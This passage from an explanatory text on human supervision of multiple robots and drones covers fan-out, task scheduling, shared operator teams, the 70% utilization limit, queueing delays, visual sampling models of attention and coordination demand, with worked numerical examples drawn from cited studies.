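|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City suggestions | 15% | 21% | 16% | 26% | All within the 95% intervals |
| Self-directed robots | 4% | 10% | 18% | 23% | Objects within the intervals; too few losses predicted for small teams |
| Both | 16% | 33% | 41% | 59% | Too many objects and too few losses predicted for every team size |

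The 59% gain is therefore an overestimate, although most of the predictions for the combined design fell within the 95% intervals. With only 16 people per group, those intervals were wide, so a prediction could fall inside them without being very accurate. In the experiment, only people using the combined design collected significantly more objects than those using the basic one.

The simulation's most informative error involved the self-directed robots. It predicted that they would reduce losses in small teams, but people in that group lost more robots than predicted. Crandall and colleagues suggest that the operators may have trusted the robots too much, though they have no direct evidence. A simulation built from recordings of people working without an aid cannot show how the aid will change their habits.

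### Which vehicle to help first

Changing the order of service can reduce waiting without making the operator work faster. Mau and Dolan give the example of two robots that need help at the same time, one for 10 seconds and the other for 5. If the operator takes the long job first, the robots are out of action for 10 and 15 seconds, a total of 25. Taking the short job first reduces the total to 20, although the operator still works for 15 seconds.

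The choice is harder if the short job arrives when the long one is already under way. Mau and Dolan assume that an interrupted job has to start again from the beginning, so the operator loses the time already spent on it. By comparing the total time out of action with and without the interruption, they find that it pays to switch only if

new job + 2 × time already spent < current job

If the operator is two seconds into a 10-second job, a new five-second job is worth an interruption because 5 + 4 is less than 10, but a new seven-second job is not.

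Mau and Dolan built a scheduling rule from this comparison and tested it in simulations against first come, first served. When jobs were similar in length, the rule cut the time robots spent out of action by 30% to 36% in large groups. When short, medium and long jobs were mixed, it cut that time by up to 54%. The operator could also attend to more robots within one neglect time. In the most extreme mix, with jobs averaging 5, 85 and 165 units of time and a neglect time of 180, the operator finished an average of 6.5 jobs instead of 1.8.

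These tests had no human participants. The simulated operator always followed the list, and the length of every job was known in advance. If job lengths are unknown, an operator cannot put the short ones first, and reordering otherwise identical vehicles does not change the average wait. Job length may be easy to estimate for a routine camera check and much harder for a robot that is stuck for an unknown reason.

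### Why fan-out can be both too low and too high

*Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau and Dolan, 2007) simulated robots surveying an area and again found that an operator could manage at least as many robots as the fan-out equation predicted. But Cummings and Mitchell, as well as Nehme, argue that the equation predicts too many vehicles.

The machine-repair figures are consistent with both views. When vehicles have a fan-out of four, an operator with six vehicles keeps 2.8 running unattended on average, compared with 2.4 for an operator with four. The larger team does more work, so fan-out is too low as a limit on useful team size. But the operator with four vehicles keeps fewer running than the three the equation predicts, and each request waits 31 seconds on average, so fan-out is too high for a mission that cannot tolerate such waits.

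Putting short jobs first raises the useful team size, but vehicles with long jobs wait longer, which is dangerous if one of them is an aircraft low on fuel. Mau and Dolan suggest giving tasks different weights when some matter more than others.

An operator can also keep the queue short by leaving some vehicles unused. Crandall and Cummings (2008), in a report also titled *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, found that people in the basic maze group did not do this well. With eight robots, the average operator sent more than six into the maze in the first minute, although results were best with four to six. In the last minute, operators hurried to redirect robots they should not have sent in, often too late to save them.

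Planning can stop requests from coinciding. *Scheduling and path-planning for operator oversight of multiple robots* (2021) describes a way to design robots' routes and behaviour so that a few operators can oversee many robots, and reports tests in simulation and on real machines. Yao and Wang, in *Optimal Real-Time Human Attention Allocation and Scheduling*, calculate when robots' requests for help will clash and schedule several people's attention accordingly. Both approaches depend on predicting when a robot will need someone, which is easier for a planned inspection than for a breakdown.

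### Sharing vehicles between operators

Two operators with eight vehicles can take four each or share all eight. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* describes the shared arrangement as a call centre, where operators serve whichever robots need help. A vehicle in the shared queue waits only if both operators are busy, whereas with separate teams it can be left waiting for its own operator while the other is idle.

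For vehicles with an average neglect time of 90 seconds and an average interaction time of 30 seconds, both exponentially distributed, sharing cuts the average wait from 31 to 21 seconds. The average number of vehicles running unattended rises from 4.8 to 5.1, but each operator is busy 85% of the time instead of 79%.

The shared team can easily lose this gain, because an operator who has not dealt with a vehicle before may need longer to understand its situation. If this adds more than about 3.5 seconds to each interaction, the shared team keeps fewer vehicles running than the two separate teams. Sharing therefore works better when operators can see a vehicle's problem on the screen than when they need to know what happened earlier.

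Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs in which either member could command any robot. In one version of the task, participants used six robots to find bombs inside buildings. In the other, they also had eight robots that cleared mines outdoors. All participants also had to answer questions from a simulated commander.

Each person in a pair kept fewer robots active than a person working alone. In the bombs-only task, the average was 2.19 robots rather than 3.47, or 37% fewer. Pairs found an average of 7.1 bombs and people working alone found 5, so each member of a pair found fewer, though this difference was not statistically significant. In the other task, pairs cleared only slightly more mines, 30.5 against 28. Most of the mines lay near the entrances of buildings, and the rest were hard to find, so a second operator could add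 little once the easy ones were gone.

The pairs gained spare capacity. In the task with both kinds of robot, each person in a pair answered 42% more of the commander's questions than a person working alone, and reported less mental effort and time pressure. Although the software let them share everything, many pairs chose to work almost as separate teams, with one person concentrating on bombs and the other on mines. Pairs that shared the mine-clearing robots more unequally tended to clear more mines, with a correlation of 0.89.

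Whetten and colleagues then used a simulation to study how an operator's spare capacity affects performance. The simulated robots had a fan-out of ten, and their performance rose steadily during an interaction and fell steadily afterwards. An operator with free time could return to a robot before its performance reached the minimum. Total performance was highest when half of the operator's capacity was free, because five robots working well achieved more than ten that repeatedly fell to the minimum. Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20% for communication. They caution that the best amount of spare capacity depends on the performance curves they assumed, and the simulation left out operator errors and the time lost switching between robots.

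## Operator utilization and the 70% limit

An operator's *utilization*, also called percent busy time, is the share of working time they spend on tasks. With vehicles that run for 90 seconds and then need 30 seconds of attention, the machine-repair calculation gives a utilization of 65% for three vehicles and 79% for four. Cummings and Mitchell write that several studies have found significantly worse performance above 70%. A 70% limit would allow the operator at most three of these vehicles.

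### What counts as busy

Cummings and Mitchell count perceiving, thinking and acting as parts of a task, but a computer log records only the actions. An operator who watches healthy aircraft cross a map for ten minutes has been working the whole time, even though utilization calculated from mouse clicks would be close to zero.

Monitoring can use up an operator's capacity without producing many commands. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* estimates that one experienced operator can monitor the health and status of up to 15 aircraft but manage the missions and payloads of no more than three. Automation may replace commands with monitoring, which would lower recorded utilization more than real workload. In *Paying Attention to the Man behind the Curtain*, Cummings and Thornburg (2011) warn electricity grid operators that more automation will not necessarily reduce their workload.

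Utilization also counts all busy time equally, which is why Cummings and Mitchell call it a gross measure. Like attention demand, it does not measure how often the operator has to switch between vehicles. An operator who is busy for 42 minutes of an hour has a utilization of 70%, whether they handle 84 interactions of 30 seconds or 504 of five seconds.

The averaging period also matters. Lee, Kolling and Lewis (2011), in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task*, point out that 70% utilization over 20 minutes could mean 14 minutes of continuous work and a six-minute break, or two rounds of seven minutes' work and a three-minute break.

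### Where the figure comes from

Researchers usually credit the 70% figure to Rouse (1983), Schmidt (1978), and an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain (2007). Schmidt wanted to know how much traffic an air traffic controller could handle. According to Lee and colleagues, Schmidt used simulations to measure how long controllers' tasks took, then used a queueing model to find the highest acceptable workload. The average delay to a task rose rapidly as utilization went from 65% to 75%. This result is about how long tasks waited, not whether busy controllers made more mistakes.

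Cummings and Guerlain studied the job of controlling Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight before that job existed. The US Navy's Tomahawk had been a "fire-and-forget" weapon, but a new version would let commanders redirect it after launch. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* explains that the Navy therefore needed a system of human control, which it had never had for this missile.

In the experiment, 42 US Navy personnel used a two-screen simulation to supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, and the operators redirected them to urgent targets while doing secondary tasks of varying complexity. New targets appeared every four minutes at the slow tempo and every two minutes at the fast one. A chart of the results in Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan's *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* gives group sizes of 14, 13 and 14 at both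 tempos, so each person apparently worked at both tempos with the same number of missiles.

Operators with 16 missiles did significantly worse on three objective performance measures and had worse situation awareness. Cummings and colleagues add that operators' time on tasks reached saturation at 16 missiles, and that the results were consistent at both tempos. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* takes the experiment as evidence that one person can control up to twelve highly autonomous missiles.

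Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70% utilization was a valid threshold for predicting a significant decline in performance, and that it might apply to other systems. But they varied the number of missiles and the tempo, not utilization itself. An operator with 16 missiles is busier than one with 12, but also has more missiles to track and more to choose from for each target, so the decline could be caused by higher utilization or by the additional missiles.

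Performance dropped at 16 missiles at both tempos, although the faster tempo doubled the rate of new targets and should have made operators busier whatever the number of missiles. The number of missiles may therefore have affected performance separately from how busy operators were, unless 16 missiles kept them close to saturation even at the slow tempo. The experiment tested no number between 12 and 16, so the exact point at which performance dropped is unknown.

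In a similar test, reported in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) had 42 students at the University of Virginia supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles, with or without a display that helped them choose which missile to redirect. The display was useful, but the results did not confirm earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance. The two tests do not directly contradict each other, because the students were not Navy personnel and some had the new display. Still, the drop at 16 missiles may depend on the people or the software.

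Lee and colleagues nevertheless consider the 70% effect robust, partly because it appeared again in a 2010 study of people who used planning software to control several drones.

### Longer waits without slower work

Delays can grow rapidly with utilization even if the operator always works at the same speed and never makes a mistake. In a simple open queue, requests arrive at random from outside and service times follow an exponential distribution. If ρ is the operator's utilization, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average service time.

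| Utilization | Average wait in service times | Average wait if service takes 30 s |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 30 s |
| 65% | 1.9 | 56 s |
| 70% | 2.3 | 70 s |
| 75% | 3.0 | 90 s |
| 80% | 4.0 | 120 s |
| 90% | 9.0 | 270 s |

As utilization rises from 65% to 75%, the wait grows by about 60%. The rapid rise in delay that Schmidt found over the same range therefore requires no psychological explanation. The curve gets steeper as utilization rises, with no special point at 70%.

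The wait at a given utilization depends on the kind of queue. If every service takes exactly 30 seconds, the waits in the table halve, and the average reaches 70 seconds only at 82% utilization. Waits are also shorter in a small, closed team of vehicles. At 79% utilization, the average wait is 31 seconds in the team of four but almost two minutes in the open queue. A limit based on delays in a steady stream of air traffic may therefore be too strict for a small team of drones.

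### Slower or less accurate work

To find out whether a heavy workload makes people worse at their tasks, researchers have to separate its effect from the effect of tasks waiting in a queue. Lee and colleagues did this with a simplified air traffic task in which a new aircraft needed a decision only after the operator had dealt with the previous one. No queue could form, so queueing could not explain any rise in errors.

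The participants were 28 students with no air traffic control experience. They set the speed of each incoming aircraft to prevent collisions. Breaks of 7.5 to 30 seconds alternated with work periods of 75 seconds to four minutes. The researchers calculated utilization from the start of the most recent break, so it was low at the beginning of a work period and reached about 90% by the end.

The error rate rose linearly with utilization. On the fitted line, it was about 28% at 33% utilization, 33% at 70%, and 36% at 90%, so going from 60% to 70% raised it as much as going from 70% to 80%. The effect did not build up from one work period to the next, and the length of the breaks made no significant difference.

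The experiment supports a psychological effect of workload but not a sudden decline at 70%. Utilization always rose with the time since the last break, so the errors might have come from the length of uninterrupted work rather than from utilization. Every trial averaged about 90% utilization, so the results cannot show how people who are busy half the time over a whole session compare with people who are almost always busy.

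### A queue with a tiring operator

Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, combined the two explanations in a model where the service time depends on how busy the operator has recently been. A number x between 0 and 1 represents recent workload. It changes according to

dx/dt = (b − x)/τ

where b is 1 when the operator is busy and 0 when they are idle. Recent workload therefore climbs towards 1 during work and falls towards 0 during rest. The constant τ determines how quickly past work stops mattering. After a rest of length τ, x has fallen to 37% of its earlier value.

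How long a task takes depends on the value of x when the operator starts it. Savla and Frazzoli mainly have in mind a U-shaped relation, in which people are slow when they have done very little, faster at a moderate workload, and slow again when they have had no rest. The software cannot interrupt a task, but it can decide when to give the operator the next one.

Under the best policy, the software releases a task only if the operator is free and x is at or below a threshold. To prove this, Savla and Frazzoli start with a cycle of one task followed by just enough rest to return x to its starting value. The shortest such cycle gives a maximum rate of work. They then show that no sequence of tasks and rests can beat this rate in the long run, and that the threshold policy achieves it.

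Suppose that τ is ten minutes and that a task takes 30 + 240(x − 0.5)² seconds. The operator needs 30 seconds when x is 0.5 and 90 seconds when x is 0 or 1. If tasks keep coming without a pause, x approaches 1 and the operator completes 40 tasks an hour. If the software waits until x falls to 0.61 before releasing each task, the operator works for about 33 seconds on each task, rests for 20 seconds, and completes 68 tasks an hour.

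The threshold can also prevent a backlog from becoming permanent. If 50 tasks arrive each hour, or one every 72 seconds, a moderately busy operator can keep up. But a large backlog could keep the operator working for so long that each task starts to take more than 72 seconds. Without enforced rest, the queue would then grow indefinitely.

In this example, the operator is busy 62% of the time under the best policy, but that figure comes entirely from the invented formula for service time. The model gives no general limit of 70% or any other value. If service time does not increase with recent workload, rest does not help, and the best policy is to release every task as soon as the operator is free. The theorem also concerns only the highest rate of work the operator can sustain. A vehicle in danger may need help at once, even if the operator would work faster after a rest.

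There is limited evidence that real operators behave this way. *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators* (Savla and Frazzoli, 2011) describes an earlier experiment, which found a U-shaped curve, as a "loose" justification. *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators* (2012) offers "preliminary empirical evidence" for applying the approach to people.

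The 2011 paper also extends the model to tasks of varying size, and finds that the maximum rate is higher than with identical tasks of the same average size. In an ordinary queue, varied service times lengthen the average wait. The two results are compatible because a team can complete more tasks per hour while individual vehicles wait longer.

Other researchers have changed what the software controls or tries to achieve. *Stabilizing a Queue Subject to Action-Dependent Server Performance* (2019) describes an earlier model that turns tasks away when the workload is too high, whereas Savla and Frazzoli's policy only delays them. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) describes work by Lin and colleagues on policies that keep the queue from growing indefinitely while minimizing the share of time the operator spends working. Such a policy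 might suit an operator who has duties besides supervising vehicles.

### Too little work

The U-shaped curve also implies that an operator can have too little to do. Researchers often base this idea on the Yerkes–Dodson law, according to which performance improves with mental arousal up to a point and then declines. The law comes from a 1908 paper on how the strength of a stimulus affects the speed of habit formation. Cummings and colleagues present a version with workload in place of arousal, and note that the best level depends on the task. The law is therefore a reason to expect performance to decline when workload is very low or very high, but it doesn't give the utilization percentages at which the decline begins.

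Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom and complacency can reduce situation awareness. During quiet periods, an operator may therefore have plenty of time to help a stopped vehicle but not notice that it has stopped.

A lower limit on utilization would be hard to establish, because low utilization can result from inattention as well as cause it. An operator who has stopped watching the screen gives few commands, so their recorded utilization falls.

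Highly autonomous vehicles make low utilization more likely. One learning robot in the test-tube task, for example, would keep its operator busy only 3% of the time, and ten would raise utilization to 30%. But adding vehicles just to keep the operator alert also increases the number that may need help at once. Other work could keep the operator busy instead, though it might distract them from the vehicles.

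### A planning margin

The evidence supports the idea that operators should not be busy all the time, but it does not establish 70% as a natural limit. Schmidt's delays follow from queueing arithmetic, the missile experiment did not isolate utilization, and Lee and colleagues found a gradual increase in errors. The figure is more useful for planning, because it leaves operators time for bursts of requests and unusually long interactions.

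Total busy time may not be the best guide to how hard the work feels. *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, by Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, used data from ten pilots who each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones. The pilots had to reroute two or four drones whenever a temporary no-fly zone appeared, and they rated their workload after each 15-minute trial.

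The researchers then tried to predict whether each rating would be high or low, using combinations of seven measures. Their best models were right about 76% of the time for effort, 75% for mental demand, 66% for time pressure and 64% for frustration. All four used the time until the pilot first sent a new route, and three used the number of routes sent. None used the total time spent changing routes, which was also one of the seven measures. The sample was small, and a researcher operated the controls for the pilots, who gave their commands aloud. The models also predicted only how pilots felt and didn't measure how well they performed.

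Applying a 70% ceiling to a team of vehicles requires care, because waiting lowers utilization. If times vary randomly, three vehicles that on average run for 90 seconds and then need 30 seconds of attention keep the operator busy 65% of the time. If the times never vary, no vehicle has to wait, so the three make more requests and utilization rises to 75%. The ceiling would then allow only two vehicles, even though the third causes no delay. When no vehicle waits, a 70% ceiling allows 0.7 times the fan-out, or 2.8 vehicles in this example.

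Even with random times, supervising three vehicles brings the operator's utilization close to the 70% limit. If the average interaction takes slightly more than 34 seconds instead of 30, utilization exceeds 70%. A designer who measured interaction time with only one vehicle could easily have underestimated it by that much.

A designer who knows how long a vehicle can safely wait can base the limit on that time. If an average wait of 20 seconds is acceptable, the operator can supervise three vehicles, with an average wait of 18 seconds and 65% utilization. If 50 seconds is acceptable, the operator can supervise five, with an average wait of 49 seconds and 89% utilization. Five vehicles meet the waiting limit but leave the operator almost no time to rest, and the calculation assumes that the operator will still work as quickly and accurately as before.

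## How operators divide their attention

Utilization measures how busy an operator is, but not whether they are attending to the right vehicle. An operator who is busy 65% of the time can still leave an aircraft circling if they spend the rest of the time watching a different one. Researchers first developed models of where people look next for aircraft cockpits, where a pilot has to track many instruments, and first tested them on dials.

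### How often a dial needs a look

In the 1950s, the psychologist John Senders used a theorem from communications engineering to work out how often a person needs to look at a moving pointer. A pointer's *bandwidth*, W, is the frequency of the fastest oscillation in its movement, in cycles per second. According to the theorem, reconstructing the whole movement takes at least 2W readings per second, so an operator needs to look once per second at a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.5.

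In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) put the average look at about 0.40 seconds, including the eye movement from one instrument to the next. The table applies this figure to the four dials in an experiment Senders published in 1964.

| Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Looks needed per second | Share of the observer's time | Looks per second, from a line fitted to the results |
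|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.16 | 6% | 0.25 |
| 0.16 | 0.32 | 13% | 0.44 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 26% | 0.83 |
| 0.64 | 1.28 | 51% | 1.61 |
| Total | 2.40 | 96% | 3.13 |

Each dial takes up a share of the observer's time equal to the number of looks it needs per second times the length of a look in seconds. The observer can keep up only if these shares total no more than 100%. A fifth dial with a bandwidth of 0.12 would need another 0.24 looks per second and bring the total to 106%.

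The limit also depends on how precisely the observer must read each dial. In Senders's theory, a look lasts K log₂(A/E) + C seconds. A is the typical size of the pointer's swing, E is the acceptable error, K is the time to take in one bit of information, and C is a fixed time for moving the eyes. If K is 0.2 and C is 0.1, a look lasts 0.3 seconds when the acceptable error is half the typical swing, and 0.7 seconds when it is an eighth. At 0.7 seconds per look, the four dials would need 168% of the observer's time.

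In the 1964 experiment, five students watched the dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that the number of looks per second closely followed the line 0.05 + 2.44W, which is slightly steeper than the predicted 2W. The line also implies 3.1 looks per second in total. The average look therefore lasted at most 0.32 seconds, so 0.40 seconds cannot be a fixed human limit.

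The agreement does not prove that people reconstruct each pointer's movement, since the students only had to notice when a pointer crossed a limit. Senders and colleagues later explained that all four pointers swung equally far and had the same limit. Under those conditions, looking in proportion to bandwidth is also the sensible way to catch crossings. The students' looking rates settled within two or three hours of practice, but they kept getting better at detecting crossings for about 20 hours.

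A second experiment, with six dials, fitted the theory less well. The bandwidths again totaled 1.2 cycles per second, but two dials moved very slowly. The figures below come from three high school students with about ten hours of practice. They include an estimate of repeat looks at the same dial, which appear the same on camera as one long look.

| Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Looks needed per second | Looks measured per second |
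|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The students looked at the slowest dial almost four times as often as the theory required, and at the fastest one not often enough. Senders and colleagues suggested that people forget a reading within the 10 or 15 seconds that the theory allows between looks at a slow dial, and have to check again. They also suspected that the pointers moved too predictably and that their swings were not quite equal.

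Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students and a modern eye tracker. The looking rates closely matched the earlier ones, but the students pressed the key within half a second of a crossing only about half the time. They did worst on the slowest dial, which should have been the easiest to keep up with, responding in time to only 31% of its crossings. An operator may likewise check a slowly drifting boat often enough and still miss the moment it leaves its patrol area.

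### Looking when trouble is likely

Under the 2W rule, an operator looks at regular intervals, whatever the last look showed. But an operator who has just seen an aircraft close to a no-fly zone has good reason to look again sooner. Senders and colleagues therefore also proposed *conditional sampling*, in which the observer looks again once the chance of a crossing reaches a level they won't accept.

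Suppose an aircraft wanders randomly about its route, and its operator will accept a 1% chance that it is beyond a boundary on one side. If the operator last saw the aircraft at a distance Y from the route, the best forecast of its distance t seconds later is ρY. The variance around that forecast is σ²(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the wandering and ρ is the correlation between positions t seconds apart. If the boundary is 2σ from the route and ρ falls as e^(−t/60), the operator needs to look again after 40 seconds at an aircraft last seen on its route, but after 8 seconds at one last seen halfway to the boundary.

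In an eye-tracking study, Eisma and colleagues found that people were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. Fast pointers also attracted more looks, even when they were moving away from the limit and posed no immediate problem.

In theory, someone who can read a pointer's speed as well as its position needs to look only half as often, W times per second instead of 2W. A display that shows the speed and direction of each vehicle's drift might therefore let the operator check less often.

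These models are harder to apply to an operator who controls a vehicle as well as watching it. Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969), in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, point out that closer control makes an instrument's deviations smaller but may require more frequent looks. If a vehicle stays on its route because the operator is controlling it closely, a designer who measured only its deviations could therefore underestimate how often the operator had to look.

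### The cost of looking and of not looking

An operator cannot tell which vehicle matters most from bandwidth alone. *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling* (Carbonell, 1966) describes how a jet pilot divides visual attention among instruments, ranking them by the risk of not looking at each one. This risk is the probability that the instrument will exceed its limit, multiplied by the severity of the consequences if it does. The risk grows until the pilot looks at the instrument, and the best choice is always to look at the one with the highest current risk.

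The same calculation works for vehicles:

| Vehicle | Chance of trouble for each second unwatched | Cost of trouble | Time since last look | Current risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.02% | 100 | 20 s | 0.4 |
| Patrol boat | 0.1% | 10 | 50 s | 0.5 |
| Ground robot | 0.5% | 1 | 60 s | 0.3 |

The operator should look at the boat next, although trouble with the aircraft would be more serious and the robot is the most likely to be in trouble. A half-second glance at the boat adds only about 0.01 to the combined risk of the aircraft and the robot. But if the boat needs 30 seconds of work, their combined risk rises by 0.75, which is more than the risk the operator removes by attending to the boat.

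Carbonell's model also assumes that looking at an instrument resets its risk to zero. This is reasonable for a pilot who can correct a small deviation at once, but an operator who looks at a stopped vehicle still has to solve the problem. According to Eisma and colleagues, Carbonell and others validated the model experimentally, but it has received little attention since.

Looking also takes time away from other work. Thomas Sheridan, who named supervisory control, asked in 1970 how often a supervisor should look. The answer depends on balancing the time each look takes against the harm from relying on old information.

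Suppose a vehicle stops without warning once an hour on average, checking it takes 2 seconds, and a second of the operator's time is worth as much as a second of the vehicle's. If the operator checks every T seconds, checking takes 2/T seconds of the operator's time per second of the mission. Each stop goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average, which adds T/7,200 seconds of lost vehicle time per second of the mission. The total is lowest when T is √(2 × 2 × 3,600), or 120 seconds.

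At that two-minute interval, the operator spends 60 seconds of each hour looking, and the vehicle stands unnoticed for another 60 seconds. Looking twice as often or half as often would raise the total from 120 seconds to 150. If each check took 8 seconds because the operator had to open another window, the best interval would double to four minutes. Eisma and colleagues noted in 2018 that nobody had tested Sheridan's model with eye-tracking equipment.

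### What draws the eye

A model of the best place to look may not predict where people actually look. Christopher Wickens and colleagues explain where people look by four influences: *salience* (how strongly something stands out), *effort* (how far the eyes or head must move), *expectancy* (how often the person expects something to change there), and *value* (how much it matters). Effort makes a look less likely, and the other three make it more likely.

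Eisma and colleagues measured how effort affects attention by rearranging their six dials. The looking rate rose by 1.00 for each additional cycle per second of bandwidth when the fastest dials were in the middle, but by only 0.44 when they were at the outer edges, because people looked too often at the slow dials in the middle. People caught 53% of crossings in the easiest arrangement and 48% in the hardest. An operator's screen could place the vehicles that need checking most often close together, although these may change during a mission.

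An accident in Senders's laboratory showed how expectancy changes. The fastest of the six dials failed while the camera was recording one student. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, nine times in the third and not at all in the tenth, and spent the spare time on the other five dials. An operator could lose interest in a reliable vehicle in the same way. If that vehicle then stops, salience may make the operator even less likely to notice, because a stopped vehicle is the least eye-catching one on a map full of moving vehicles.

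Expectancy and value are hard to separate. An early study of 40 pilots used how often they looked at each cockpit instrument during landings as a measure of its importance. The psychologist Neville Moray later suggested that the pilots may have looked most at the instruments that moved fastest. Nobody could check, because the study had not recorded the instruments' readings. The six-dial experiments could not separate the two either, since every dial was equally important.

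Warnings can help operators notice a vehicle's needs. In the maze task that Crandall and Cummings used, a warning appeared beside a robot's button when the robot had reached its destination, needed help with an object, or was carrying an object without orders to leave. During the last minute, another warning appeared if a robot had no orders to leave. The software warned only of problems it detected, so a robot heading for a poorly chosen destination would not attract attention.

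Sound can supplement a crowded screen. Senders and colleagues treated attention as a single channel that handles one thing at a time. They cited evidence that using additional senses makes people less likely to miss a signal but does not greatly increase how much information they can process. An audible alarm may therefore help an operator notice a stopped vehicle sooner, without giving them more time to deal with it.

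### From a glance to a diagnosis

An operator who only had to glance at each vehicle for 0.4 seconds every 90 seconds could watch 225 of them. If each vehicle needs 30 seconds of work after every 90 seconds on its own, the number falls to four. The dial models can estimate the time spent checking vehicles, but in the second case the operator spends almost all of the time finding out what is wrong and fixing it.

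Some interventions take much longer than 30 seconds. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, cite a study of remote driving in which interventions averaged 161 seconds, or about as long as 400 glances. They doubt that an operator can take over one vehicle for that long and still monitor the others.

Checking vehicles leaves an operator less time for repairing them. Suppose each vehicle needs 30 seconds of interaction in a 120-second cycle, and the operator glances at it for one second in every ten while it runs. The glances add 9 seconds per cycle, which raises the vehicle's share of the operator's time from 25% to 32.5%. The operator can then supervise three such vehicles instead of four, unless the measured interaction time already included the glances. Warnings could save some of this time, but only if operators trusted them enough to stop checking.

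Switching between vehicles also takes longer than switching between dials, because the operator has to recall what each vehicle was doing. Crandall and Cummings define *switching time* more narrowly, as the time an operator takes to decide which robot to attend to next. Both kinds of delay make fewer, longer visits more efficient. If an operator needs five seconds to reorient, 30 seconds of work takes 35 seconds in one visit and 45 seconds in three. The frequent short looks that suit a panel of dials would therefore waste time on a vehicle with a complicated problem.

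An operator can also lose time by choosing the wrong vehicle. Suppose one vehicle has just stopped and another can run for 60 more seconds. Helping the stopped vehicle first gets it running again in 30 seconds, before the other needs attention. Starting with the running one leaves the stopped vehicle idle for an extra 30 seconds. With three vehicles and about 90 interactions an hour, making this mistake one time in ten would waste 4.5 minutes of vehicle time each hour, or about 3% of the team's running time.

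Crandall and Cummings propose measuring how well an operator divides attention as the percentage of the operator's choices that match the best possible policy. They concede that nobody may ever know the best policy for a real mission, but researchers can sometimes approximate it from the curves that describe how robots perform with and without attention. One method is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a mission to find the best choice in each situation. The measure can distinguish an operator who is too slow from one who works quickly on the wrong robots, and the two need different kinds of help.

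Recent work with drones suggests that people change how they divide their attention as a fleet grows. In the *FleetScape* study, six experienced pilots kept track of the mission with 5 to 10 simulated drones. With more than 10, they increasingly waited for problems and then reacted to them. In Wickens's terms, they seem to have relied less on expectancy and more on salience. Six pilots using one display cannot establish where this change generally happens, but the change matters for safety because an operator who waits for alerts will miss any problem that does not trigger one.

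Attending to one drone on that display also conflicted with watching the rest. An early version automatically centred, enlarged and followed whichever drone the pilot selected. This got pilots to the drone faster, but they said it disrupted their awareness of the wider mission. The designers switched to a gentler zoom and added a small map that always showed the whole fleet.

When vehicles need help at predictable places, a planner can schedule them so that no two need the operator at once. Nickerson and Skiena consider self-driving cars that need a remote driver's full attention at each roundabout. Suppose a car reaches one roundabout two minutes after setting out and another after five, and takes a minute to cross each. If two more cars follow at one-minute intervals, the operator can drive all three through each roundabout in turn. But a single car following three minutes behind would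 reach the first roundabout just as the leader reached the second, so a larger gap can be worse than a smaller one.

The plan works only if the cars keep their spacing. If a car can safely pull over, it can wait before a roundabout until the operator is free. If the cars cannot stop and traffic may push them closer together, Nickerson and Skiena recommend sending them through the city one at a time.

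## Coordination demand

When robots share a job, one robot's movement can force the operator to attend to another. Suppose an operator uses two robots to push a box along a corridor, one at each rear corner. When one robot pushes, the box turns, and the operator has to move the other robot to straighten it. Then the first robot needs attention again. The first robot might run alone for 90 seconds in an empty corridor, but if its partner turns the box too far after 10 seconds, the first robot's neglect time is only 10 seconds.

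The fan-out equation assumes that a researcher can measure neglect time with one vehicle. When two robots push a box together, each robot's neglect time depends on what the other does, so a researcher cannot use tests of a single robot to predict how many robots an operator can manage.

### Occupied time

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh extended the neglect model to cover such tasks. They divided a vehicle's neglect time into two parts. During *occupied time* (OT), the operator controls other vehicles to keep them in step with this one. The rest is *free time* (FT), which the operator can spend on anything else. A vehicle's *coordination demand* (CD) is the occupied share of its neglect time:

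CD = OT/NT = 1 − FT/NT

The result is 0 for an independent vehicle and 1 if coordination leaves no free time. A related measure, *team attention demand*, also includes the vehicle's own interaction time: (IT + OT)/(IT + NT).

Suppose vehicle A has a neglect time of 90 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, and works with a partner, B. The table shows how many independent vehicles of the same kind the operator could supervise in the remaining time.

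| Time spent on B while A runs | Coordination demand of A | Team attention demand | Independent vehicles added | Total vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 33% | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 60 s | 67% | 75% | 1 | 3 |
| 90 s | 100% | 100% | 0 | 2 |

A coordination demand of 33% does not reduce the number of vehicles the operator can supervise here, because B would have needed 30 seconds of attention even if working alone. Only time beyond those 30 seconds reduces the number, and the formula does not separate this extra time from the time B would need anyway. The table also relies on free time coming in unbroken 30-second stretches, which frequent returns to B would break up.

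### Pushing a box

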